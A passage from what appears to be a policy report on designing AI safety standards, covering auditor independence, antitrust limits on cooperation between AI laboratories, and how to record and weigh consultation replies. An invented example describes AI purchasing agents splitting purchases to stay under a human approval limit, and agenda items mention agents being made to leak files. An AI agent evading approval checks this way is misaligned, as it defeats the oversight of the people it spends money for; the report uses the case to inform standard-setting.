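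The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and help fund them from industry fees. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell that would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need. The first proposal deals mainly with who chooses the auditor and the second with what the auditor can see, so a reliable audit would probably need both.

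Even then, outsiders have to trust an evaluator's word because they can't examine the log themselves. Evaluators may also grow sympathetic to the people they work beside every day. A standards body that relies on an evaluator should publish who chose and paid them, what they examined and what the company refused to show them. It should also occasionally ask a second evaluator to read the same file.

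## Rivalry between laboratories and the limits set by competition law

Laboratories compete for customers, staff and investors, and a safety standard can change which of them does well. Each laboratory therefore has reasons to hold back or slant its evidence. Competition law also limits what rivals may say to one another when a standards body brings them together.

### How a standard can favour one laboratory

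The simplest way for a laboratory to gain from a standard is for the standard to require what the laboratory already does. If its own staff spend ten weeks trying to break each model before release, a standard that requires ten weeks of such testing adds no work. A rival that relies on automated tests and outside evaluators has to hire people and delay its next product, even if its approach is equally safe. The first laboratory's engineers may sincerely think their method is better because it is the one they know, so a committee shouldn't assume bad faith.

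A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. A $2 million annual audit takes 0.01% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, and 20% at one that earns $10 million. The small company may leave the market, and the large one may recover the audit fee from the customers it gains.

Safety thresholds can work in a similar way. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter essay from July 2026, points out that a company that helps set a threshold for a class of models influences whether and when a competitor's model can pass it. Developers of open-weight models are especially exposed to rules written with other models in mind. A company that runs a model on its own servers can comply with a duty to withdraw it within a day if it proves dangerous, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The duty might still be justified,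 but the committee should know that it may rule out open-weight release.

*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares this danger to makers of new medicines designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered a similar charge in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below certain revenue or spending levels. A committee can check this claim clause by clause, which is more useful than arguing about motives. Such exemptions help a company of twenty people but do less for a developer just above the limit, which may face the same compliance costs as Google with a tiny fraction of the revenue.

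### Why laboratories withhold evidence

A laboratory may stay silent about a safety problem even when everyone would be better off if all laboratories spoke. For example, laboratories A and B might each know of a different fault that a common safety test misses. If either tells the standards body, the standard improves and prevents accidents that would frighten customers away from the whole industry, which benefits each laboratory by 2 units. But the laboratory that discloses the fault also loses 3 units, because customers and journalists learn about its failure. A protected channel that hides the laboratory's name and the sensitive details reduces that loss to 1 unit.

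| What happens | Open submission (cost 3) | Protected channel (cost 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both disclose | Each gains 1 | Each gains 3 |
| Only A discloses | A loses 1, B gains 2 | A gains 1, B gains 2 |
| Neither discloses | 0 for both | 0 for both |

With open submissions, A does better by withholding whatever B does. If B discloses, A gets 2 by withholding and 1 by disclosing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 1 by disclosing. B reasons the same way, so neither discloses and both get 0, although each would have gained 1 if both had disclosed. With the protected channel, A does better by disclosing, because it gets 3 rather than 2 if B discloses, and 1 rather than 0 if B withholds. The same is true for B, so both laboratories disclose.

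Each laboratory considers whether it would gain more than it would lose by disclosing. Adding more laboratories doesn't help. With five of them, one disclosure would be worth 10 to the industry, but the laboratory making it would still gain 2 and lose 3.

The example leaves out the business that A loses when B gains from its disclosure. If A loses half a point for every point B gains, and B gains 2, A loses another 1. Even through the protected channel, A's net gain falls to 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and any fiercer competition would make A stay silent again. A protected channel is therefore likely to work best for faults that threaten the whole industry's reputation, and worst for knowledge that gives one laboratory a lead.

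Protection also doesn't prevent misleading answers. Suppose A could use the same channel to exaggerate the weaknesses of a test that B relies on, which would push the standard towards A's own method. A has a net gain of 1 if it tells the truth and 2 if it exaggerates without being caught. If the body catches A, the damage to its credibility leaves it 4 worse off. A's expected gain from exaggerating is then 2 minus 4 times the chance of detection, so A does better by telling the truth only if that chance is above one in four. Secrecy probably lowers the chance because B never sees the claim and can't correct it, which gives the body a good reason to ask for the underlying test log.

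A laboratory's silence about its test results can be informative. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if a seller can prove how good a product is, sceptical buyers will assume the worst about a seller who says nothing, so nearly every seller has a reason to speak. The argument works only if the buyers know that the seller has the information. A standards body can come closer to meeting that condition by asking every laboratory whether it has run a certain test, and how many times, before asking for the results. If a laboratory says it has run the test six times but declines to discuss the results, the body has some reason to suspect that they were unfavourable.

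### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Lawfare explains that courts usually apply one of two tests. They treat the most plainly harmful agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal "per se", which means companies cannot defend them by offering a justification. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Companies that break the law can face criminal fines, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

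Competition law applies to agreements, so a laboratory may slow down on its own for any reason. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts two arrangements. In one, several laboratories promise to slow their progress together. In the other, they invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own schedule. A court would look much more favourably on the second.

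A safety purpose doesn't generally excuse an agreement that restricts competition. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless design and dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because a company can't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The engineers' concern was plausible, but the Court left it to Congress to decide whether an industry should compete less.

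Rivals can also face competition lawsuits without meeting. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case against Atlantic City casino hotels, which allegedly gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to the same pricing program. A federal appeals court revived the case in July 2026, although another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas the year before. A standards body that collects plans from several laboratories might become a go-between in the same way if it told one of them when another intended to release a model.

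### Petitioning the government and its limits

Companies may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this protection in 1961, when it held that railways hadn't broken the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws against truckers. The protection therefore usually covers laboratories that send a federal agency a joint reply to a request for information.

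The protection for asking doesn't extend to every way of applying pressure. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, and most observers thought the old fees had been far too low. The Supreme Court still held in 1990 that the boycott was illegal per se. By the same logic, laboratories may jointly ask for a rule on testing, but they would take a serious risk by agreeing to withhold their models until they got it.

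Under American competition law, a private standards body does not count as part of government, even if governments copy its standards into law. The Supreme Court ruled so in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a case about the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code, which most states and many cities adopted. A maker of plastic tubing for electrical wires proposed that the code permit its product, and an expert panel agreed. Makers of steel tubing then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. Allied Tube alone recruited 155, including a sales director's wife. Organisers with walkie-talkies told the recruits when to vote, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

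The steel companies hadn't broken the association's rules. But the Court held that the petitioning protection didn't cover Allied Tube, because the company had an economic interest in the decision and had helped make it in a private body made up partly of competitors. The Court added that the company could have presented accurate scientific evidence to the body, or lobbied governments directly.

The ruling fits exploratory consultation quite well, because a laboratory that supplies accurate evidence without voting is doing roughly what the Court recommended. The danger returns if a standards body counts replies as votes, since a company can recruit respondents as easily as Allied Tube recruited members.

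### Partial protection and official guidance

A federal law from 2004 gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the authorities in time owes a successful plaintiff only the plaintiff's actual losses, rather than triple that amount. To qualify, the body needs open and balanced procedures, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. But the law excludes the companies that take part, so a laboratory whose engineer sits on a protected committee may not be protected itself. The law also doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing plans that the standard doesn't require. It is less clear whether it covers open questions that a body asks before deciding to write a standard.

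Official guidance is most helpful on sharing information about attacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share enforcement of competition law, said in a 2014 statement that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to cause problems. According to Mondaq, the statement covered technical facts, such as how to recognise and defend against an attack, as distinct from prices, costs, customers, output and strategic plans. An AI developer that warns others about a new kind of prompt injection is doing something very similar.

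For other kinds of cooperation, the agencies had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they published in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. These included a "safety zone" in which the agencies would normally leave a project alone if the participants together had no more than 20% of the market. *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that in February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines and took comments until May, but had issued no new guidelines by July. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, suggested a 25% limit for joint research.

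The loss of the safety zone probably matters more to small developers than to the leading laboratories. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would together hold more than 20% or 25% of most markets a court might define, so the safety zone wouldn't have covered them. Ten small companies wanting to share the cost of developing a test could have relied on it.

### Sorting an agenda

A standards body can use these rules to check what it plans to discuss with rival laboratories in the room.

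| Agenda item | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How attackers made an agent leak files, and which defence worked | Safe | This is technical threat information, much like that in the 2014 statement |
| Which completed tests missed faults in models already on sale | Safe | The facts are technical and in the past, as long as nobody adds costs or customers |
| How capable a model should be before a standard requires extra tests | Doubtful | Standards often contain thresholds, but this one could keep a rival's model off the market |
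| When each laboratory plans to release its next model | Doubtful, so leave it out | Exchanging plans isn't always illegal, but it helps rivals coordinate |
| A common surcharge to pay for safety testing | Unlawful | This is price fixing, whatever the money is for |

The body can make the third item safer by asking each laboratory separately for evidence about the threshold and making the decision itself. It could also ask what went wrong at different levels of capability rather than which level the laboratories could all accept.

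It is harder to say whether competition law allows a joint pause in AI development. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a pause as an agreement to restrict output, which is illegal per se if the companies have no purpose beyond the restriction. Lawfare calls it a hard case, and Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) says only that antitrust law "might prevent" one. A pause that lasted until developers had fixed a specific fault would be easier to defend than a general promise to go slower. Participants in an exploratory consultation do not need to negotiate either.

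### The position in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking it. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, work on a standard does not normally breach Article 101 if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, companies are free to ignore the standard, and anyone can use it on fair terms. EU law is stricter than American law about exchanging future plans. The Commission may treat an exchange of intended prices or quantities as unlawful without showing that it had any effect, and the Court of Justice has held that a single meeting can be enough to break the law.

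Technical talks between competitors can break competition law when the companies agree to limit how well their products perform, as a case about diesel cars shows. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss cleaning exhaust gases with a fluid called AdBlue. The European Commission found in 2021 that they had agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and had avoided competing to clean the gases better than the law required. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to the same engineers' work on a standard shape for the opening through which drivers fill the tank.

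Under the guidelines, encouragement from a public authority also doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful. For example, model providers could discuss test methods with the chairs at the AI Office's workshops on the EU Code, but the Office's invitation wouldn't have protected them if they had agreed on release dates during a break.

### The waiver dispute of 2026

The legal limits became a public controversy on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight summarises its three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, which needs no agreement between rivals. Laboratories in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to development, and finally other governments would join. The second step, which caused the legal trouble, might include limits on the computing power used for training, or checkpoints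 at which a model with a certain dangerous ability would have to pass specific tests before its developer could continue.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Amodei wrote that the government didn't have to take part in the laboratories' discussions but would need to issue a "narrow waiver" of competition law for some conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company saw no need to wait for an exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, as saying that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

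The two companies' positions are closer than they look. As OpenAI said, existing law leaves room to discuss attacks, tests and incidents. A shared limit on how fast companies develop their models carries much more legal risk, and Anthropic most needed permission for that.

Speaking for himself, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, which he compared to digging a moat. The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who was running its Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate work on safety and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. The department was also considering new guidance. Mondaq reports that two former Biden administration officials, Lina Khan of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Antitrust Division, also saw no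 need for an exemption, so the scepticism was bipartisan.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, given how much a large company can gain from expensive rules, but it doesn't settle whether legal uncertainty prevents useful work. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the fear of an investigation may deter laboratories from joint testing and information sharing, even when these are clearly beneficial. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer, saw more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested. The law didn't stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from holding weeks of talks, though outsiders can't tell which subjects their lawyers told them to avoid.

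Private lawsuits make a waiver from an agency less valuable. On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of all such subscribers. They claimed that the chief executives' public statements supporting the essay amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The claims are unproven, and public agreement with an essay may be weak evidence of a pact. But an agency's promise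 not to sue would not have stopped the plaintiffs. Courts can take official guidance into account, but only Congress can create a new exemption.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, before later negotiations. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, were behind the proposal. It doesn't seem to have become law by mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking competition experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an exemption was needed. Most said no but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Schnabel and Crane were more favourable to legislation in August, when they supported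 a bill to protect legitimate work on security risks in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

In the meantime, a laboratory can describe a planned project to the Justice Department, which states in a "business review letter" whether it currently intends to sue. The letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs. It may also take months, so the procedure would suit a permanent programme of joint testing better than a single workshop.

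A standards body that only wants evidence can proceed with its consultation without waiting for any of this. Laboratories can tell it what their tests found and what accidents happened without agreeing on how fast to develop their next models.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

While officials argued about exemptions, three laboratories were planning a standards body of their own. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, he proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

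In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead with a joint safety body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's provisional name and says that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has explained how it would enforce the standards. By early December, no large news outlet appeared to have reported a launch.

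The comparison with FINRA is weaker than it sounds because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and has to approve most changes to its rules. Courts tolerate an industry writing its own rules in large part because of public supervision. Without such supervision, the new authority would be a private body of competitors, much like the association in *Allied Tube*. It could qualify for the partial protection in the 2004 law only if it opened its procedures and balanced its membership, and even then the protection wouldn't cover its founders.

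Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules, but asked who would write them and who could take part. Gomez runs a smaller competitor and has an interest in the answer, but that doesn't invalidate his question. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, and Bill Gates also criticised self-regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted binding international rules instead of voluntary ones.

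The authority could answer part of Gomez's objection by holding an exploratory consultation before it writes anything, as long as it also asks companies that aren't members.

The authority would also complicate other bodies' consultations. If NIST received one reply from the authority and one from each founder, all recommending the same test, it might count one agreed position as four sources. NIST should ask each laboratory separately what it had found before the authority settled its view, and where it disagreed with the others.

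### Running a meeting between rivals

Separate meetings should be the default for discussing failures, costs or unreleased models. They carry less legal risk, provided that staff don't pass one company's plans to the next, and engineers usually say more when competitors aren't listening. Joint meetings are worthwhile when laboratories can correct or complete each other's accounts, for example when several have seen the same attack.

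Individual interviews work best when they come before a joint meeting. Staff interview each developer, remove names and sensitive details, and bring the resulting list of problems to the meeting. Nobody then has to admit a failure in front of competitors, and participants can concentrate on whether they have seen the same problems.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued that joint work between laboratories can benefit consumers and build trust if the right antitrust procedures are in place, but warned that cooperation can also slow progress or make products more alike. Meetings held under these procedures should have a chair who owns no shares in an AI company, has no consulting contract with one, and has enough technical knowledge to notice when a question about testing has become one about product plans. A retired engineer from another safety-critical industry might do this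 better than a famous AI researcher who has worked with many of the participants.

The body should have its own competition lawyer present, with the power to stop the discussion. Companies may bring lawyers too, but one each is enough, because each additional lawyer tends to make the engineers more cautious. Volunteers who maintain an open-weight model may have no lawyer, so the body's lawyer should explain the rules to everyone beforehand, while making clear that they don't represent any participant.

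The agenda should be public at least a week in advance and specific enough for an outsider to object to it. "Future approaches to testing" invites people to discuss their plans. "Faults that testing missed in models released before June" covers much the same experience without doing so. The chair shouldn't accept new items on the day, and could open the meeting like this:

> We're here to describe tests on models that are already on the market. Please don't mention prices, customers, release dates or plans for new models. We won't ask you to agree on anything, and we won't take a vote. If I interrupt you, please stop. If the conversation carries on after that, leave the room, and we'll record the time you left.

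These rules also have to cover breaks, dinners and online chat, because competition law applies to them. In a video meeting, the organiser can turn off private messages between participants.

The body has to reserve places for developers too small to keep a policy team. Of twelve places for developers, it might give four to the leading laboratories and eight to smaller companies and makers of open-weight models, with no more than one person from each. It should pay the smaller developers for their time, as it would pay members of a citizens' panel. Their presence makes it harder for the largest companies to agree on a requirement that only the largest can meet, though it doesn't make an unlawful discussion lawful.

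Smaller developers also have evidence of their own. For example, a company that adapts someone else's open-weight model can report whether the original safeguards survived the changes, which the original developer may never find out. Twelve people can't represent thousands of developers, so the body should publish the same questions for everyone else and follow up with anyone whose written reply contradicts what was said at the meeting.

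## Recording, weighing and answering what was said

An exploratory consultation has no draft text that outsiders can compare with the comments to see which ones the standards body ignored. They depend instead on the consultation record, the published account of who spoke to the body, when, and what they said.

### What the record should hold

The record should begin with every version of the questions the body asked, because different wording might have produced different answers. It should list every meeting and every piece of evidence, and name the organisations that did not accept an invitation, so readers can tell whether the body never contacted tenants' associations or wrote to three of them and got no reply. An organisation's name should be left out if it would expose a confidential source.

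In an invented consultation on AI agents that make purchases, one entry might read:

> On 14 May, two of our staff held a 50-minute video call with three engineers and a lawyer from a payments company, at the company's request. They described agents that split a large purchase into small ones to stay under an approval limit. They gave us a log of 212 such purchases. We have left out customers' names, and we have left out the exact method because it still works. We asked how many purchases the agents made in total, and the company declined to say.

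The refusal belongs in the record because 212 split purchases could be a large share of the total or a tiny one.

The body should also record the requests it turns down. In November 2023 NIST held a workshop to plan the work of the new US AI Safety Institute. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, recalls asking that every working group, not only the one on society and technology, deal with concerns such as bias. She writes that nobody addressed the point, and that the society group later became one on safety and security. This is one participant's account, and NIST may have had good reasons, but she could have disputed them if NIST had published them.

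### Contact logs and open meetings

American agencies have no general duty to log private contacts before they publish a proposal. In 2014 the Administrative Conference of the United States advised them not to restrict such contacts at that stage, because informal conversations help officials learn about a problem.

In most Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rulemakings, anyone who privately argues a point to officials has to file a public memo, normally within two business days, that lists who attended and summarises what they said. This takes the agency little effort, but staff need to check the memo because the visitor chooses what to emphasise. The FCC normally exempts a "notice of inquiry", its name for an open list of questions, so the logging tends to start only after the exploratory stage, when industry has already had most of its early access. A standards body could require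 the same memos but include the exploratory stage.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires an advisory committee to announce its meetings at least 15 days ahead, normally hold them in public, and keep minutes of who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded. The committee can close a meeting for certain reasons, such as to protect trade secrets.

The Act generally doesn't apply when an agency collects individual views without seeking a group's joint advice. The D.C. Circuit made this distinction in 1993, in a case about the health care task force that Hillary Clinton led. Meeting notes should also report individual views, such as that five engineers had seen a fault and two doubted it was common, rather than what "the group concluded".

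Since January 2025, European Commission managers have had to publish minutes of their meetings with interest representatives. The Commission also keeps a public register of its expert groups, with their agendas and minutes. It usually publishes the replies to its public consultations with a short factual summary. These rules don't bind CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations.

### From replies to arguments

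Staff usually start by grouping near-identical replies. Software can break each text into short overlapping runs of words and compare them to group copies of a letter, even if some senders changed a sentence. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method on 42.3 million comments that Americans sent to federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. They could link only about 18% of the comments to an agency's response. Agencies looked much more responsive when each group of copies was counted once, with a share between 27% and 87%, depending on the agency.

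Discarding short replies is riskier than grouping copies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 replies to 40 American consultations on AI and excluded 10,452 for being under two pages, including 8,327 from individuals. That made sense for a study of citations, but a consulting body shouldn't do the same, because a nurse can describe a dangerous fault in a hundred words. The body also has to open attachments, because Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, found that 57% of the comments they collected from the EPA had content only in an attached file.

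Next, staff split each distinct reply into its arguments and separate the factual claims from the preferences. Someone might write that agents shouldn't spend money because people approve purchases without reading them. The body can check whether people do this, but the view that agents shouldn't spend money is a preference. Another respondent could accept the same claim and ask for fewer, clearer prompts instead. If staff record only "opposes agents spending money", they lose the claim that both respondents agree on.

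For each factual claim, staff should note whether it rests on first-hand experience, data, a citation or nothing. A long list of references is a poor guide to quality. Tran and colleagues found that a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of all self-citations, and that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in replies of the same length. However, they measured citations and references, and a developer that describes its own test results may cite nothing.

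The categories can also favour some respondents. In Spangher and colleagues' data, 63% of industry's arguments were mainly about economic costs and benefits, and 67% of law firms' were about legal authority, while individuals' concerns were spread much more widely. A coding sheet with columns for cost and legality would put most individuals' concerns under "other". It is better to draw up the categories after reading a sample of replies from every kind of respondent.

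### An example with 9,012 replies

Suppose the body asks what has gone wrong when AI agents make purchases. It receives 9,000 replies through a campaign group's website, all making one argument in nearly the same words. Another 12 people and companies write separately and make six other arguments.

| Argument | Replies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A person should approve every purchase, because agents make mistakes | 9,000 | A preference and a general claim |
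| People stop reading approval prompts when they get too many | 3 | Usage data from two developers, one user's account |
| Agents split purchases to stay under the approval limit | 1 | A log of 212 purchases |
| Blind users can't operate the approval screen | 2 | First-hand accounts |
| When an agent uses a stolen card, the card's owner never sees the prompt | 2 | First-hand accounts |
| Approving every purchase would cost small firms more than the agent saves | 3 | Rough cost estimates |
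| The company that supplies an agent should pay for its mistakes | 1 | A preference |

A count of responses would accurately show that 99.9% of respondents want a person to approve every purchase, and a committee that read nothing else would probably require it. A summary of the respondents' reasons would show the committee four ways approval can fail and a dispute over whether it is worthwhile. The committee would then want to know what makes approval work before requiring it.

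The body needs to consider both public concern and technical evidence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on AI in rulemaking, sensibly proposes counting form letters as a sign of how much the public cares, but not as independent technical evidence. But a count of 9,000 letters also reflects the size of the campaign's mailing list. Only a survey of a random sample could estimate how many people hold the view.

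One weakness of listing arguments is that a person's opinion about who should pay gets the same space as a transaction log. The column on the basis for each argument partly corrects this. Staff should also search the 9,000 letters for anything senders added. If 30 of them added a sentence about what an agent had bought with their money, the software may have hidden the most useful evidence in the campaign.

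### Mass and machine-written comments

Some comment campaigns are fraudulent. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, and that many used real people's names without permission. Many of the fake comments came from templates, which made them easier to detect. A language model can word thousands of comments differently, and software that looks for shared phrases may treat each one as a separate comment.

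Spangher and colleagues tested what such letters might contain by asking several models to comment on proposed rules in 558 proceedings. The models imitated the style of human comments fairly well, but only 18% to 30% of their claims matched one a human had made about the same rule. The table shows the results for one model, GPT-5 mini.

| Share of claims that... | Human commenters | GPT-5 mini |
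|---|---|---|
| recommend modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| oppose it outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| argue about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| argue from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

If many people submitted text like this, a body running a consultation would receive many polite requests for adjustments and underestimate the opposition. The test is limited, though, because it included no model newer than GPT-5, from August 2025, and the models commented on finished proposals without a real person's story to work from.

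Someone who writes poor English may use AI to describe something that really happened to them, so it would be wrong to discard a reply for sounding artificial. The body can contact a sample of respondents and ask a follow-up question, such as what the shop said when they tried to return the goods. It can also group replies by both argument and wording. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests flagging near-duplicates that a single organisation generates with AI, which is fairer than trying to detect AI use in general.

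### AI summaries and their errors

At least seven American federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 1,260 comments about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. Four models sorted the comments in two ways.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell support from opposition | 91% to 96% correct, depending on the model and instructions |
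| Pick the main argument from an expert list of 17 categories | 41% to 70% correct, depending on the model |
| Name the main argument without a list | All four models agreed on 1.4% of comments |

Some of the models' errors on arguments may be reasonable readings, because a comment can make several points at once and the researchers scored the models against their own labels for 150 comments. Even so, the models were best at recognising support and opposition, which matters least in an exploratory consultation, where respondents have no proposal to support or oppose. An agency that used one model and checked only whether it recognised opposition would have thought the results excellent.

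AI summaries can also leave people out. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that bias in summaries of parliamentary debates came mainly from omitting speakers' contributions, much less from misstating them. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), models rewrote replies to a French citizens' consultation, and human annotators had to restore some information and delete some.

To find omissions, staff should pick distinct replies at random and look for each one's arguments in the summary, because reading the summary alone won't show what was left out. If one reply in twenty is missing from the summary, a check of 60 replies has about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission.

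They should also label some replies before seeing the software's labels. The human annotator who worked with Najera and colleagues changed 21 of 40 labels after seeing what the models had written, and 12 of the new labels matched a reading the models had suggested. The annotator may have learned something or simply deferred to the models, and the counts don't show which.

### Answering without a commitment

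The body should publish a summary of the evidence before it adopts a preliminary view, so that people can correct its understanding while it is still forming one. For the consultation on purchases, the summary might say:

> People told us about four ways approval can fail. We have checked one of them, split purchases, against a log. Respondents disagree about whether a person should approve every purchase. A campaign sent 9,000 letters in favour, while three small firms said that approving every purchase would cost them more than the agent saves. We don't know how often people approve purchases without reading the prompt, or whether clearer prompts would help. We haven't decided whether the standard will cover approval. If we have misreported what you said, please tell us by 30 June.

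Participants can correct the standards body's account of what they said. The body should keep the first version online and mark what changed and who requested it, identifying confidential sources only by a description such as "a developer". Otherwise a company could quietly soften an admission after its lawyers had read it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is a model for responding to comments on a draft. The expert group behind it published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions. The final report summarised them without naming anyone and explained how the group had used them. An exploratory body has no draft to change, but it can say what it will do about each open question, for instance run a test, commission a survey or take no action. When it does publish a draft, it should return to the summary and explain how it dealt with each argument.

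### Measuring influence

The usual way to measure influence is to compare what people asked for with the later text. Spangher and colleagues did this for comments they could match to a changed or new provision. Of the comments matched to changed provisions, agencies had directly adopted wording from 11% and responded in their own words to another 12%. For comments matched to new provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%.

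Counting how often an agency mentions a comment is less informative. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

Fan and Yao looked at 12,243 obligations in EPA proposals, such as deadlines and duties to report. The agency later revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, but only 52% of the others. This difference may arise because rules that attract many comments change more throughout, rather than because the comments influenced the agency. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Most of the revisions were to obligations that nobody in the sample had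 commented on.

Their software also did not reliably separate important changes from minor ones. Among 116 heavily discussed obligations, it classed 58 changes as light editing. After reading them all, the researchers classed only 15 changes that way, because a few new words can alter what a company has to do.

Even if the text matches a request exactly, the request may not have caused the change. The committee may have already planned it or learned about the problem from someone else. The treatment of discrimination in the EU Code has several possible explanations for the same reason. A reply may also have had influence that the published text doesn't show, since a good reply may persuade a committee to drop a clause before anyone outside has seen it.

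A body can collect better evidence of whether the replies changed the standard if each committee member privately lists the problems they expect it to address before anyone opens the replies. These lists are individual hunches, so the body still has no preliminary view. It would publish them later, along with its reasons for each clause. If no member had listed split purchases, and the minutes show that the committee added a clause on them after reading the log, then the payments company very probably prompted the clause. If every member had already listed human approval, the 9,000 letters probably weren't the reason it was included, though they may have made it harder to remove.

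### When others control the decision

The US testing centre, now called CAISSI, raises a different problem, because people outside it may control what happens to its findings. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. AP's November account of informal reporting to the White House relies on two former officials.

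Critics told AP they worried that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. AP reported no case of this happening. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

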